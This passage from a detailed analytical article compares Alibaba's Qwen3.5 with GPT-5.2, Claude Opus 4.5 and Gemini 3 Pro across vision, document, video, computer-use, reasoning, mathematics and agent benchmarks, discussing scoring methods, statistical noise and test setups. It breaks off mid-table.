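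Qwen3.5 also trails on several other visual tests of this kind. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has difficult medical questions with images, it scores 70.0, behind Gemini's 76.0 and GPT-5.2's 73.3. On SimpleVQA, it is six points behind Gemini. MMVU, which has expert-level questions about videos, is the only visual test on which it ranks last. Qwen3.5 also leads none of the knowledge tests in the language half of the table. It may process images about as well as the best US models but lack some of the knowledge needed to answer questions about them.

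The two easier medical tests fit this pattern less well. Qwen3.5 is first on PMC-VQA, with 64.2 against Gemini's 62.3, and second to Gemini on SLAKE, with 79.9 against 81.3.

### Documents and text recognition

According to The Decoder, Qwen3.5 leads "in most document comprehension and text recognition tests". In Alibaba's table, Qwen3.5 is first on three of the six tests in this group.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
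|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | convert pages into text | 85.7 | 87.7 | 88.5 | 90.8 |
| CC-OCR | read text in many kinds of image | 70.3 | 76.9 | 79.0 | 82.0 |
| OCRBench | read signs, handwriting and formulas | 80.7 | 85.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| CharXiv | reason about charts in research papers | 82.1 | 68.5 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| AI2D | answer questions about science diagrams | 92.2 | 87.7 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
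| MMLongBench-Doc | answer questions about long documents | – | 61.9 | 60.5 | 61.5 |

The claim is right for text recognition but wrong for comprehension. Qwen3.5 wins the three tests that mainly require reading what is on the page, but not the three that require answering questions about the content.

"Most" would also be correct if it meant that Qwen3.5 beats each US model on most of the tests they share. It beats GPT-5.2 on four of five, Claude on five of six and Gemini on four of six. On each of the three comprehension tests, it loses to a different US model, by at most 1.3 points. These gaps are too small to show that it is worse at comprehension, so the fairest summary is that Qwen3.5 is ahead in reading text and level in understanding documents.

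OmniDocBench is the most practical of the six, because many companies need to turn scanned pages into searchable text. Moonshot's report gives the formula behind its scores:

(1 − normalised edit distance) × 100

The edit distance is the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's text into the correct text. Dividing it by the length of the text gives a normalized distance from 0 to 1. If a model reads "invoice 1807" as "invoice 1801", one of 12 characters is wrong, so the normalized distance is 0.083 and the score is 91.7. Every character counts equally, so a wrong digit in an amount lowers the score no more than a wrong letter in a greeting.

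*Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces Google's result for Gemini 3 Pro, a distance of 0.115, which the formula converts to the 88.5 that Alibaba reports. If Alibaba scored its own model the same way, Qwen3.5's distance is 0.092, 20 percent lower than Gemini's.

However, Alibaba does not say how it calculated the score. It lists 84.5 for the older Qwen3-VL, 2.5 points higher than the 82.0 Moonshot measured. That gap is slightly larger than Qwen3.5's lead over Gemini, so the lead could disappear if the gap comes from a more generous calculation that Alibaba also used for Qwen3.5.

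OCRBench, with 1,000 questions, provides firmer support. Qwen3.5's 2.7-point lead over Gemini is just large enough to be meaningful, and Moonshot's figure for Gemini, 90.3, is almost the same as Alibaba's. Qwen3.5 also leads by three points on CC-OCR, but Alibaba researchers built that test, so the company may have used it to guide model development. Even Qwen3-VL scores 81.5 on it, above all three US models.

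The CharXiv scores in the table apparently all come from runs without tools. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3 Pro outperforms the human baseline on this test, and Qwen3.5 is only 0.6 points behind Gemini. But GPT-5.2 scores 88.7 with Python, almost eight points above Qwen3.5's score, so Alibaba's row does not show that the models are equal at analysing charts when tools are available.

### Photographs and physical space

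| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealWorldQA | everyday scenes | 83.3 | 77.0 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| MMStar | questions that require the image | 77.1 | 73.2 | 83.1 | 83.8 |
| HallusionBench | illusions and misleading images | 65.2 | 64.1 | 68.6 | 71.4 |
| MMBench | general image understanding | 88.2 | 89.2 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| SimpleVQA | facts about pictures | 55.8 | 65.7 | 73.2 | 67.1 |
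| EmbSpatialBench | positions of objects | 81.3 | 75.7 | 61.2 | 84.5 |
| LingoQA | driving scenes | 68.8 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 81.6 |
| ERQA | reasoning for robots | 59.8 | 46.8 | 70.5 | 67.5 |
| CountBench | counting objects | 91.9 | 90.6 | 97.3 | 97.2 |

Qwen3.5 and Gemini are close on general questions about images. Qwen3.5 is first on RealWorldQA and MMStar by less than a point, and the two models tie on MMBench. Of these tests, Qwen3.5 leads by more than a point only on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model's answers match an image that is an optical illusion or contradicts common knowledge.

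The spatial tests matter for robots and cars. EmbSpatialBench consists of questions about a scene from a robot's viewpoint, such as which of two objects is closer. Qwen3.5 is first, 3.2 points ahead of GPT-5.2. Gemini's score of 61.2 is hard to believe, because it is 23 points below that of the older Qwen3-VL, and Gemini leads on ERQA, which tests similar skills. Perhaps Gemini gave its answers in a format the grader could not parse.

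Gemini leads Qwen3.5 by three points on ERQA, a test from Google. ERQA has 400 questions, so the gap is about 12 questions, which is within the range of chance. On LingoQA, which has questions about what is happening on the road and what the driver should do, Qwen3.5 leads Claude by 2.8 points and the other two models by much more. In one of the demonstrations Alibaba published with the model, Qwen3.5 also processes traffic videos and explains driving decisions based on the traffic lights.

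Three further tests, RefCOCO, ODInW13 and RefSpatialBench, require a model to mark objects or places in an image. Gemini is the only US model with scores on them, and Qwen3.5 beats it by 8.2, 0.7 and 8.1 points. No US model has scores on Hypersim, SUNRGBD or Nuscene, which test how well a model perceives scenes in three dimensions.

### Video

Qwen3.5 is first on only one of seven video rows. Gemini leads on four and GPT-5.2 on two.

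| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-MME with subtitles | 86.0 | 77.6 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Video-MME without subtitles | 85.8 | 81.4 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| VideoMMMU | 85.9 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 84.7 |
| MLVU | 85.6 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| MVBench | 78.1 | 67.2 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| LVBench | 73.7 | 57.3 | 76.2 | 75.5 |
| MMVU | 80.8 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 75.4 |

Subtitles raise Qwen3.5's score on Video-MME by 3.8 points but Gemini's by only 0.7, so Qwen3.5 seems to rely more on the words and Gemini to get more from the pictures. Claude's score is 3.8 points lower with subtitles, probably because its two figures come from different test runs. The score with subtitles matches Moonshot's measurement, and Moonshot did not report one without them.

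Video results also depend on how many still frames the tester takes from each video to give the model. Moonshot took 128 frames from each short video and 2,048 from each long one, at a lower resolution. For an hour-long film, 2,048 frames is one every 1.8 seconds, so a brief event can fall between two frames. Qwen's sample code defaults to two frames per second, which would be 14,400 frames for the two-hour maximum that Alibaba advertises. Alibaba does not say how many frames it used for its own scores or whether it used the same number for rival models. Most of the gaps between Qwen3.5 and the leader are three points or less, so the number of frames could change the order.

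### Operating computers and phones

OSWorld-Verified tests how well a model can control a desktop computer using screenshots. The model receives a task, such as editing a spreadsheet, and a screenshot of the desktop. It replies with an action, such as a click or a keystroke, gets a new screenshot, and continues until it signals that the task is finished. Moonshot's setup allowed up to 100 steps and gave the model the last three screenshots.

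Claude scores 66.3, the highest of the US models, and Qwen3.5 scores 62.2. The test has about 360 tasks, so the 4.1-point gap is not conclusive. GPT-5.2's published scores vary too widely for a close comparison, and no score is listed for Gemini. Qwen3.5's most striking gain is over Alibaba's previous-generation model, Qwen3-VL, which scores 38.1 and fails most of the tasks.

ScreenSpot Pro tests only one part of this skill, finding the right place to click. Qwen3.5 scores 65.6, 20 points above Claude and 7 below Gemini. The test has roughly 1,600 targets, so Gemini's lead is too large to be sampling noise. Qwen3.5 and Gemini both score well below the 86.3 that GPT-5.2 reached with Python.

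Oddly, Claude is much worse than Qwen3.5 at finding buttons but slightly better at completing tasks that consist of clicking them. Ordinary desktop programs have larger buttons than professional software, and a model can correct a missed click when it sees the next screenshot. Planning and recovering from errors may therefore matter more than precise vision on OSWorld-Verified. Qwen3.5 also scores 66.8 on AndroidWorld, a similar test on phones. Alibaba gives no AndroidWorld score for any US model.

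### Training on text and images together

Alibaba attributes Qwen3.5's visual ability partly to how it trained the model. It says it trained Qwen3.5 on text and images together from an early stage, which it calls early fusion, and used far more visual data than for the previous generation. Many earlier systems began as pure language models, and their developers later attached a vision encoder and continued training with images.

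An experiment by Moonshot gives the method some independent support. Moonshot kept the total amount of text and image data constant and varied when images were introduced and how large their share was. Early fusion with a modest share of images tended to give the best results. When images came in later, the model's language ability dropped before it recovered. Moonshot's explanation is that the sudden arrival of image tokens disrupts what the model has already learned about language.

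Qwen3.5 also beats Qwen3-VL on all 44 vision rows, as one would expect if the new training worked. But Alibaba gave Qwen3.5 a new architecture, more total parameters, more training data and much more reinforcement learning at the same time. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* lists even the vision encoder as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot separate the effects of these changes.

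The pattern of the gains suggests that early fusion is only part of the explanation. Several of the smallest gains are on tests of basic perception (0.2 points on EmbSpatialBench, 0.5 on CC-OCR and 1.2 on RefCOCO). The largest are on tests that also require reasoning or a series of actions, such as OSWorld-Verified (24 points), MedXpertQA-MM (22) and BabyVision (21 without code). More reinforcement learning would explain this at least as well as better vision. Some of the perception scores were already high, though, and had less room to rise.

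Comparisons with other companies' models also do not show whether early fusion explains Qwen3.5's vision scores. Moonshot used early fusion for Kimi K2.5 too, yet Qwen3.5 beats that model on 29 of the 36 vision rows where both have scores. Gemini, the strongest US model on most of these tests, already led LMArena's image rankings when DeepLearning.AI published *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, before Qwen3.5 came out. Google has not disclosed enough about Gemini's training to show whether the two models are good at vision for the same reason. To test its explanation, Alibaba would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with images from the start and one with images added later, and publish both sets of scores.

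## Reasoning and science: behind GPT-5.2 on every test

Alibaba's table has five tests under "Reasoning" and three under "STEM". Qwen3.5 trails GPT-5.2 on all eight, Gemini on seven and Claude on six.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | programming contest problems | 87.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 83.6 |
| HMMT February 2025 | contest mathematics | 99.4 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 94.8 |
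| HMMT November 2025 | contest mathematics | 100 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | olympiad problems with short answers | 86.3 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| AIME 2026 | contest mathematics | 96.7 | 93.3 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate science questions | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 88.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions in many fields | 35.5 | 30.8 | 37.5 | 28.7 |
| HLE-Verified | corrected version of the same exam | 43.3 | 38.8 | 48.0 | 37.6 |

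The Decoder correctly reported that Qwen3.5 trails the competition in reasoning, citing LiveCodeBench and AIME 2026. Qwen3.5 loses 21 of its 24 comparisons with the US models. It beats Claude on the February HMMT and GPQA, and Gemini on AIME 2026. With the two other Chinese models included, it ranks last or second to last on all five reasoning tests.

Most of the deficits are small, though. Only those on the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam are both large and clearly not due to chance.

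### Contest mathematics

AIME and HMMT are American contests for strong high-school students. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can grade it and a lucky guess is very unlikely. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on new competitions, found that by 2025 the best models did far better on both contests than the top 1 percent of human participants.

Each of the three contests in Alibaba's table has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The next table converts the scores into problems solved.

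| Contest | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2025 | 29.8 | 27.9 | 29.2 | 28.4 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 27.8 |
| AIME 2026 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 27.2 | 27.4 |
| **All 90 problems** | **88.8** | **83.9** | **84.4** | **83.6** |

The fractional scores come from averaging over several runs. Qwen3.5's 91.3 on AIME 2026 requires at least five runs of 30 problems, and five runs would mean 137 of 150 answers were correct. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro on that test is a fifth of a problem per run.

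Over all 90 contest mathematics problems, Qwen3.5, Claude and Gemini are within one problem of each other. GPT-5.2 is about five problems (5.8 points) ahead. If the models' errors were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. But GPT-5.2 also came first in all three contests, so its lead is probably real.

GPT-5.2 scores too close to the maximum on these contests for them to show how large its lead would be on harder problems. It solved every problem in the November HMMT, and Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* reports that it scored 99.0 percent on the previous year's AIME.

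### Olympiad and programming problems

Scores on IMOAnswerBench are further from the maximum. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind built the benchmark from 400 national and international olympiad problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Many olympiad problems require a proof, so the researchers reworded some of them to have a short answer that is easy to check.

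They also altered the problems so that a model could not simply recall a published solution. One Austrian problem concerns three positive numbers *x*, *y* and *z*. The altered version replaces them with *a* + *b* − *c*, *b* + *c* − *a* and *c* + *a* − *b*, where *a*, *b* and *c* are the side lengths of a triangle. These expressions are positive for any triangle, so the mathematics is the same even though the problem looks different. Every model the researchers tested did worse on the altered problems.

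An AI model grades the answers because the same answer can take several forms. For example, "all real numbers except −4" must count as equal to the same set written as two intervals. The grader agreed with human experts on 98.9 percent of 800 solutions. In eight of its nine mistakes, it marked a correct answer wrong. Alibaba does not say whether it used the same grader.

Qwen3.5 scored 80.9, solving about 324 problems, 22 fewer than GPT-5.2, 12 fewer than Claude and 10 fewer than Gemini. On a test of this size, only the gap to GPT-5.2 is large enough to be meaningful, and only barely. The special version of Gemini that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad scored 80.0. Qwen3.5, an ordinary downloadable model, matched it on short answers about half a year later, although the Olympiad requires full proofs.

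In LiveCodeBench, the model writes programs to solve programming contest problems, and each program must produce the right output on a set of test cases. Qwen3.5 is 7.1 points behind Gemini, 4.1 behind GPT-5.2 and 1.2 behind Claude. Testers often use only the newest problems in the collection, and Alibaba does not say how many it used. If it used 1,000, the gaps to Gemini and GPT-5.2 are both too large to be explained by chance, but if it used 150, chance could explain either one.

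Claude leads on these two tests, but Moonshot measured lower scores for Claude that would put Qwen3.5 ahead on both. Qwen3.5 would then trail Claude on four of the eight rows instead of six.

### Science questions

The GPQA paper describes its graduate-level questions as "Google-proof", meaning a web search is not enough to find the answers. Qwen3.5 got 175 of the 198 questions in the Diamond set right, eight fewer than GPT-5.2, seven fewer than Gemini and about three more than Claude.

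Qwen3.5 did not keep its lead over Claude in an outside test. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)* reports 85 percent for Alibaba's hosted version, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* lists 86 for Claude, 91 for GPT-5.2 and 93 for Gemini. One point is about two questions, so Qwen3.5 and Claude are effectively tied. The larger gaps with GPT-5.2 and Gemini appear in both sets of results.

### Humanity's Last Exam

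Qwen3.5 falls furthest behind on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions that experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. It trails GPT-5.2 by the equivalent of about 170 questions and Gemini by about 220. Both gaps are far too large to be due to chance, even with the slightly lower score that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.2. The 2.1-point gap between Qwen3.5 and Claude could be due to chance.

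Many of the exam's official answers are wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) checked all 2,500 questions and accepted only 668 unchanged. It corrected 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain, mostly because settling them would require further assumptions or more specialised knowledge.

One faulty question concerns speculative decoding, a method for speeding up a language model. A fast draft model proposes each token, and the main model accepts it with probability

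min(1, *P*<sub>main</sub> / *P*<sub>draft</sub>)

where the two *P*s are the probabilities that the models assign to that token. The question asks for the acceptance rate when the draft model and the main model are the same. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original answer key gave "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences between programs on a graphics processor. A model that reasoned correctly about the method lost the point.

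Correcting such errors raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 14 to 52 percent on the items whose question or answer the researchers changed. Across the whole text-only exam, the models they tested gained 8 to 12 points.

Everyone on the HLE-Verified team worked at Alibaba, many of them in the Qwen team, so the company wrote part of the answer key for a test in its own benchmark table. Outside experts proposed corrections, and the team's own specialists made the final decisions. As a check, the team also had several leading AI models, which it did not name, attempt the questions. If these included Qwen models, a corrected answer could in principle be biased towards the one a Qwen model would give.

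The results show no sign of this. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points from the corrections, less than Claude (8.8), GPT-5.2 (9.95) or the Chinese rival DeepSeek-V3.2 (11.5), and slightly more than Gemini (7.8). Zhai and colleagues list Qwen3.5-Plus among the models they evaluated, but their results table omits it, so Qwen3.5's 37.6 comes only from the release table.

Alibaba evidently took the US models' scores from this study, which lists GPT-5.2 as "High". That setting is probably one step below the maximum effort OpenAI used for its own results, so GPT-5.2 might have scored slightly higher at maximum effort. GPT-5.2 still leads Qwen3.5 by 5.7 points on the corrected exam, and Gemini leads it by 10.4, so faulty answers do not explain Qwen3.5's deficit.

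### Alibaba's older model is ahead

Qwen3.5 also trails Qwen3-Max-Thinking, Alibaba's closed flagship model when Qwen3.5 came out. The older model scores higher than Qwen3.5 on all five tests in the reasoning group, and Kimi K2.5 scores higher on four.

| Test | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 85.9 | 85.0 | 83.6 |
| HMMT February 2025 | 98.0 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
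| HMMT November 2025 | 94.7 | 91.1 | 92.7 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 83.9 | 81.8 | 80.9 |
| AIME 2026 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91.3 |

None of the gaps between the two Alibaba models would mean much alone. On each of the three mathematics contests, the older model leads by at most one problem. But it leads in all five rows, and if the models were equally good, one or the other would do that only about 6 percent of the time. Alibaba also presumably tested both models the same way, so there is much less uncertainty about settings than in comparisons with the US models.

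Qwen3.5 beats Qwen3-Max-Thinking on 28 of the 40 language tests, ties on three and loses on nine. Seven of the nine losses are on the five reasoning tests and the two HLE tests, with and without tools. Qwen3.5 wins all ten tests of general and coding agents, one of them by 30 points.

Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.5 also generates text 8.6 times as fast as Qwen3-Max with 32,000 tokens in context, and 19 times as fast with 256,000. For many users, that would make up for scoring two or three points lower on contest problems.

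### Possible explanations

Qwen3.5's smaller size is the most obvious possible explanation for its lower scores. Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters and Kimi K2.5 about a trillion, compared with 397 billion for Qwen3.5. Kimi K2.5 also uses 32 billion parameters for each token, nearly twice as many as Qwen3.5. The US models are probably larger too, but their sizes are unknown.

Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.5 models provide some evidence. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5 27B*, a copy of that model's technical description, lists scores for three of them. The last row is Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

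| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) | HLE | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 22.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27 | 27 | 24.3 | 85.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | 10 | 25.3 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 28.7 | 88.4 |

Having more parameters in total and using more per token both seem to help. The 27B model has fewer total parameters than the 35B model but uses nine times as many per token, and it scores higher. The 122B model uses fewer per token than the 27B model but has far more in total, and it scores slightly higher again.

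But the HLE score rises by only 3.4 points from 122 to 397 billion parameters, or about two points per doubling. At that rate, matching GPT-5.2 through size alone would take more than three further doublings, to roughly four trillion parameters. This is a crude extrapolation from two models, but it suggests that the US models' advantage on HLE has causes besides size.

Size is a weaker explanation for why Qwen3.5 trails the two other Chinese models. Alibaba says Qwen3.5's base model, the network before later training, performs about as well as Qwen3-Max's. In Alibaba's published comparison with the base model of Kimi K2, the predecessor of Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5's base model was ahead on all five reasoning and science tests, including mathematics problems (74.1 against 71.5) and GPQA (54.6 against 46.8). Moonshot trained its model further before releasing Kimi K2.5, so the comparison is not exact,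 but Qwen3.5 does not seem to have started from a weaker base.

That points to the later training, especially how much of it went into agent tasks. Alibaba illustrated the gains from reinforcement learning with the models' average rank on five agent benchmarks rather than with any mathematics test.

Outside tests show the same difference in emphasis. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking had improved on its preview version mainly in general reasoning and instruction following, and that its HLE score had doubled to 26 percent. Three weeks later, it found that Qwen3.5 had improved on Qwen3-235B mainly in agent tasks. In Epoch AI's tests on mock AIME problems, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 87 percent, the same as an open-weight Alibaba model from July 2025, presumably Qwen3-235B. In the seven months between the two, Alibaba's models evidently improved mostly in other skills.

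The small Qwen3.5 models show a similar pattern. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open weights MoE performers...*, the 9B model beats OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on most language tests, but not on most reasoning and coding tasks. The same is true of the 4B model against gpt-oss-20b. Because the weakness appears throughout the family, it is more likely to come from shared training than from the size of any one model, although OpenAI's larger models may have more capacity for reasoning.

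None of this proves that agent training made Qwen3.5 worse at mathematics, because Alibaba may have put less effort into mathematics this time. To find out, Alibaba would have to train the same base model with different mixtures of tasks and compare the results.

Reasoning effort could also explain part of the gap. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at its maximum setting, and Alibaba does not say how much reasoning it allowed Qwen3.5. But effort probably does not explain why Qwen3.5 trails Kimi K2.5, because the two used similar numbers of output tokens on Artificial Analysis' test suite, about 86 million and 89 million. More computation also brings only small gains near the top of these tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, which works longer on each problem, scored 36.6 on HLE and 100 on the February HMMT, compared with 34.5 and 99.4 for the standard version.

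A newer benchmark shows how much training can improve a model without making it larger. *The Endless Exam* (Zhang, 2026) tests models on constructing mathematical objects, such as the largest possible network in which any two points are at most five steps apart. A score of 100 means a model's constructions match the reference solutions on average. Qwen3.5-27B scored 16 and the later Qwen3.8-27B, which also has 27 billion parameters, scored 38. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning, because Qwen3.8 used more output tokens than any other model for which Zhang reports a full count.

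Gaps in factual knowledge probably also lower Qwen3.5's HLE score. It does well on contests that require almost no specialised facts but badly on HLE, which requires many, and its results on visual tests fit the same pattern. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, Epoch AI gives Qwen3.5-Plus 25 percent, GPT-5.2 37 and Claude 46. Oddly, Alibaba's smaller model from July 2025 scored 40, so a larger model does not always have better factual recall. With web search and other tools, Qwen3.5 overtakes all three US models on HLE, which would be expected if missing facts were a large part of the problem.

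### Newer and harder tests

Of the eight tests, only AIME 2026 has problems newer than all three US models. The MathArena project also ran AIME 2026, along with the 33 problems of the February 2026 HMMT. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the project's later report from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, concludes that both contests have become too easy to separate the best models. Its results table covers newer models than the four compared here.

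According to the report, human graders found that Qwen3.5's solutions to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, where a model must justify every step, were often too short and left out important details. They found GPT-5.4's proofs the easiest to follow.

Contests with short answers may understate the gap between Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's models. The report found a larger gap between open and closed models on proofs and research problems than on final answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best open model it tested, trailed GPT-5.4 by six points on final answers (76 to 82 percent) and by 34 on the Olympiad proofs (61 to 95 percent). But the pattern does not hold for every closed model, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 47 percent on the proofs. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly estimates from private tests that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and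 closed models by almost a factor of two.

Three harder tests could show whether this is true of Qwen3.5, but published results for it are missing.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4, original version | 17 | – | 19 | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected version | 32 | 5 | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 52.9 | 37.6 | 31.1 | – |

FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems that professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Tier 4 is the hardest part, and some of its problems would take a specialist several days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python code and use up to a million tokens per problem. It must then submit a short program that returns the answer.

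On the original Tier 4, GPT-5.2 solved eight of 48 problems and Gemini nine, according to the percentages in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.2 solved about 13 of the 41 private problems and Claude two. That gap is far larger than any in Alibaba's table, where Claude trails GPT-5.2 by at most seven points on a mathematics contest. Qwen3.5 is level with Claude on those contests, but that is weak evidence of how it would do on research mathematics.

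OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which could give its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no evidence of such an advantage on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55 percent of the others.

ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The model sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The scores in the table come from the three companies' launch results. The test needs almost no factual knowledge, so a result for Qwen3.5 would help distinguish weak reasoning from missing facts. The organisers keep 120 tasks off the public web but acknowledge in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that running them through commercial interfaces carries some risk of leaks.

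The third test, CritPt, has research-level problems in physics. Artificial Analysis runs it, but its report on Qwen3.5's release gives no separate score.

The best models have since reached 97 percent on both 2026 contests and 100 percent on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4. With a specially adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra has scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2. Open models have also improved, but more slowly. Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 solved about 39 percent of Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code...*.

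## Agents, web search and software work

Unlike a question test, which ends when the model answers, an agent test requires a series of actions, sometimes hundreds, each depending on the result of the one before, so small error rates compound. A model that makes mistakes on 1 percent of steps and never corrects them would complete a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time (0.99<sup>100</sup>).

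The harness matters more in agent tests than in question-and-answer tests, because it sets which tools the model has, how much of each result it sees and when a run stops. Alibaba's table has 15 agent rows, not counting the screen-use tests in its vision half. Qwen3.5 ranks first on two, both web-search tests, and last on one, a coding test.

### How a customer-service test works

The benchmark that Alibaba lists as TAU2-Bench is τ²-bench, which Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) built at the software company Sierra. It has 50 airline, 115 retail and 114 telecom tasks. For the airline tasks, the tested model gets a written company policy and 12 tools for reading or changing a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions that the tested model cannot see. The two exchange messages while the tested model looks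 up the booking, checks the policy, and makes or refuses the requested change.

A program then compares the database with the state it should be in. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), the match has to be exact, so a friendly conversation that leaves the wrong flight in the database fails.

In the telecom tasks, the customer has tools too. If mobile data does not work abroad, the model may have to enable roaming in the company's system and then talk the customer through changing a setting on a simulated phone. The program then checks whether the phone has a connection. When Barres and colleagues let two 2025 OpenAI models operate the phone themselves, the models' success rates rose by 18 and 25 points, so guiding another person accounted for much of the difficulty. That difficulty has almost disappeared for newer models. OpenAI reports 98.7 percent for GPT-5.2 on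 the telecom tasks, and Anthropic reports 98.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

The differences between the leading models therefore come mostly from the airline and retail tasks, where the simulated customer is less reliable. Human reviewers found that the customer made the task impossible in 13 percent of airline conversations and 12 percent of retail ones, for example by asking for the wrong thing. Barres and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the customer, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 and added instructions to help the Claude model being tested avoid its known mistakes. Alibaba says it followed the official setup except for the airline corrections, so Qwen3.5 probably dealt with a different customer than Claude did.

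Qwen3.5 scores 86.7 on τ²-bench, against 91.6 for Claude, 87.1 for GPT-5.2 and 85.4 for Gemini. If the score is a plain average of the benchmark's three task groups, its standard error is about 2.2 points, and a gap between two models would have to be about six points to be distinguishable from chance. Qwen3.5 is within five points of each of the other models.

Alibaba Cloud says every model got Anthropic's corrected airline tasks, which is plausible for GPT-5.2. OpenAI published 82.0 for retail and no airline score, so an average of 87.1 implies 80.6 on the airline tasks. But Gemini's score probably comes from the uncorrected tasks. The corrections raised the airline scores of three Claude models by 7 to 18 points. A similar rise would lift Gemini's average to at least 87.9 and put Qwen3.5 last of the four.

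### The six general agent tests

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | calling software functions | 63.1 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| TAU2-Bench | customer service | 87.1 | 91.6 | 85.4 | 86.7 |
| VITA-Bench | everyday services such as deliveries and travel | 38.2 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 49.7 |
| DeepPlanning | long plans with many constraints | 44.6 | 33.9 | 23.3 | 34.3 |
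| Tool Decathlon | long tasks across many applications | 43.8 | 43.5 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| MCP-Mark | work in services such as GitHub | 57.5 | 42.3 | 53.9 | 46.1 |

Qwen3.5 is second on two of these tests and third on four. In the published results, it is the only one of the four models that never comes last. GPT-5.2 is first on three tests and last on two, and Claude is first on three and last on one. Qwen3.5 beats Gemini on four tests, and GPT-5.2 and Claude on two each.

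GPT-5.2 is 11.4 points ahead of Qwen3.5 on MCP-Mark and 11.5 behind it on VITA-Bench. GPT-5.2 also has the lowest BFCL-V4 score of the six models in the table, 63.1, even though it leads three other tests of tool use. Perhaps it wrote its function calls in a format that the grader did not accept.

Scores on MCP-Mark can depend on how much text a tool is allowed to return. The benchmark tests models on tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to other software. One tool controls a web browser and can return a whole page, and Alibaba cut such responses off at 32,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on another Chinese open-weight model, describes what can happen without a limit. The model kept rechecking its work, often filled its 128,000-token context window on the browser and GitHub tasks, and lost points as a result. Cutting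 responses makes this less likely but can remove information the model needs. Alibaba does not say whether the US models ran with the same limit.

### Searching the web with limited memory

| Test | Task | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | expert questions | 45.5 | 43.4 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
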